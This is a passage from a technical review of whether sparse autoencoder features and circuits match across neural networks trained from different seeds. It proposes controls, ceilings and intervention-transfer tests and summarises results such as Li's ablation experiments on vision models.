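The ceiling has to come from SAEs of the same size, because the overlap between seeds appears to fall as SAEs get wider. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), SAEs from different seeds shared 91.8% of their latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the widest also allowed twice as many active latents. The scores need checking too, as Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited a standard set of SAE quality measures, partly by recomputing them on a fixed SAE with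 new seeds, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

Pairing latents by a measure makes them look good on that measure, so it is better to pair them by one criterion and score them by another. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for a vision model. It pairs latents once by decoder direction and once by the images that activate them, and computes three measures of consistency under each pairing.

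Researchers can also separate the hypotheses by pairing features in A and B in two ways, by decoder direction and by response. Rotational sameness predicts that if B's decoder directions are rotated and paired with the nearest directions in A, the partners' responses will agree almost as well as the ceiling allows. Literal sameness predicts that this pairing will work without a rotation. If partners found by their responses come close to the ceiling but their directions don't line up after rotation, that would refute rotational sameness but not universality of features. Statistical sameness predicts scores near the floor under either pairing.

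### Carrying interventions across

A steering vector tests whether a direction has the same effect in both networks. Researchers would build the vector in A, apply the fitted rotation, and add the result to B's activations. They would compare its effect with the effects of the unrotated vector, randomly rotated copies of it, the original vector transformed by the affine map, and a vector built in B itself. The measurement has to show which way the output changes, so they could use the change in probability of positive words but not KL divergence, which measures only the size of the change.

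A random rotation is a weak control because it usually sends the vector into directions along which B's activations vary little, where the vector could have an unusually large or small effect. A rotation fitted to shuffled tokens is a better control because it still tends to send high-variance directions in one network to high-variance directions in the other.

Under literal sameness, the unrotated vector should work as well as B's own. Under rotational sameness, the rotated vector should work about as well as B's own, and the affine map should add nothing. Under linear sameness, the affine-mapped vector should clearly outperform the rotated one. If the rotated vector does no better than the shuffled control, the rotation matched only the statistics. Chen and colleagues steered Gemma models through affine maps with mixed success, but nobody appears to have compared a rotated vector with these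 controls.

Li (2026) applied similar controls to SAEs from different seeds on a single network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li trained five SAEs at a time on one layer of a vision model, either DINOv2 or SigLIP, and paired their latents one to one by decoder direction. To ablate a latent, Li subtracted its contribution from the layer's activations and ran the rest of the model. If the output changes by δ when one latent is ablated and by δ′ when its partner is, the pair passes if

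‖δ′ − δ‖² / ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25,

with both sums taken over the same held-out images. A partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-width SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with an SAE whose decoder directions stay random, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
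| Pairs with an SAE trained on noise of matched covariance, of 2,560 | not run | 0 | 1 |

Li also reassigned the partners at random among trained latents, and none of the 4,608 pairs passed. Unlike explained variance, this test distinguishes real features from noise with the same covariance. The range from 12% to 70% also shows that an intervention needs its own ceiling. If only 12% of ablations carry over between two SAEs on one network, a low rate between two networks would be weak evidence against universality.

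Similar directions were necessary but not sufficient. At DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs whose encoder and decoder cosines both exceeded 0.7 still failed. Li gives a formula for how much two latents' contributions differ at the layer itself:

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. If c = 0.95 and r = 1 but ρ = 0.6, the difference is 0.86, far above the limit of 0.25. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a latent that had a cosine of 0.92 with a known feature but never fired when that feature was present.

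Li's formula predicted the outcome of the ablation for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so it is a quick first check. However, one pair that agreed closely at the layer (0.178) differed at the output (0.451), and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

Ablation removes a feature, and substitution replaces it with its supposed counterpart. Li mentions that Cao and colleagues used substitution to check matches between layers of one language model. Both methods would work between two language models, but researchers would have to compare effects on the predicted probabilities, since the models' internal vectors have different coordinates.

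### Comparing feature-to-feature weights

Comparing the two networks' tables of weights between matched features tests whether those features belong to matching circuits. As before, the ceiling for the tables comes from comparing two SAEs trained on the same network. If the features match as well as their ceiling allows, but the tables agree no better than when the feature pairs are shuffled, the networks share features but not circuits. The comparison can't distinguish rotational from linear sameness, because both kinds of map cancel out.

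Decoder cosines cannot replace the weights. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that these cosines show whether two features write in similar directions, not whether one drives the other. Two features can jointly activate a third even if neither has a high cosine with it, so the comparison should keep small weights as well as large ones.

This test also needs a positive control, a case where the right answer is a perfect match. One can take a trained network, make a copy with a randomly rotated residual stream and reordered neurons and heads, and run the procedure on the original and the copy. McCann aligned his first toy network with itself and got an error of about 10⁻¹⁰, which he cites as evidence that his search was adequate. But he doesn't mention transforming the copy first, and without that step the search could have started at the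 solution.

### Predictions and progress so far

The table gives the predictions for two language models that differ only in seed. "Not run" means that no published result appears to exist.

| Test | Literal | Rotational | Linear | Merely statistical | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens and refit | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls | Score hardly changes | Not run for transferred SAEs; McCann tried matched noise on toy models with 104,448 weights |
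| Fit maps on one text, score on another | No map needed | Rotation as good as affine map | Affine map clearly better | No map predicts individual tokens | Not run for seeds of a language model; Ognev and colleagues found ridge maps better than rotations between different models of 1–2 billion parameters |
| One rotation for all layers | No rotation needed | As good as separate rotations | No prediction | No rotation predicts individual tokens | Not run |
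| Features scored against a ceiling | Near ceiling without rotation | Near ceiling after rotation | Near ceiling only after affine map | Near chance | By responses alone, up to 2.8 billion parameters (Wang and colleagues); after rotation, Pythia-70M without a ceiling (McCann) |
| Interventions carried across | Unrotated vector works | Rotated vector works | Affine map needed | No better than shuffled control | Affine maps from Gemma-2-2B to 9B (Chen and colleagues); rotations not run; ablations within one vision model (Li) |
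| Feature-to-feature weights | Equal if circuits match | Equal if circuits match | Equal if circuits match | No agreement | Not run for language models |
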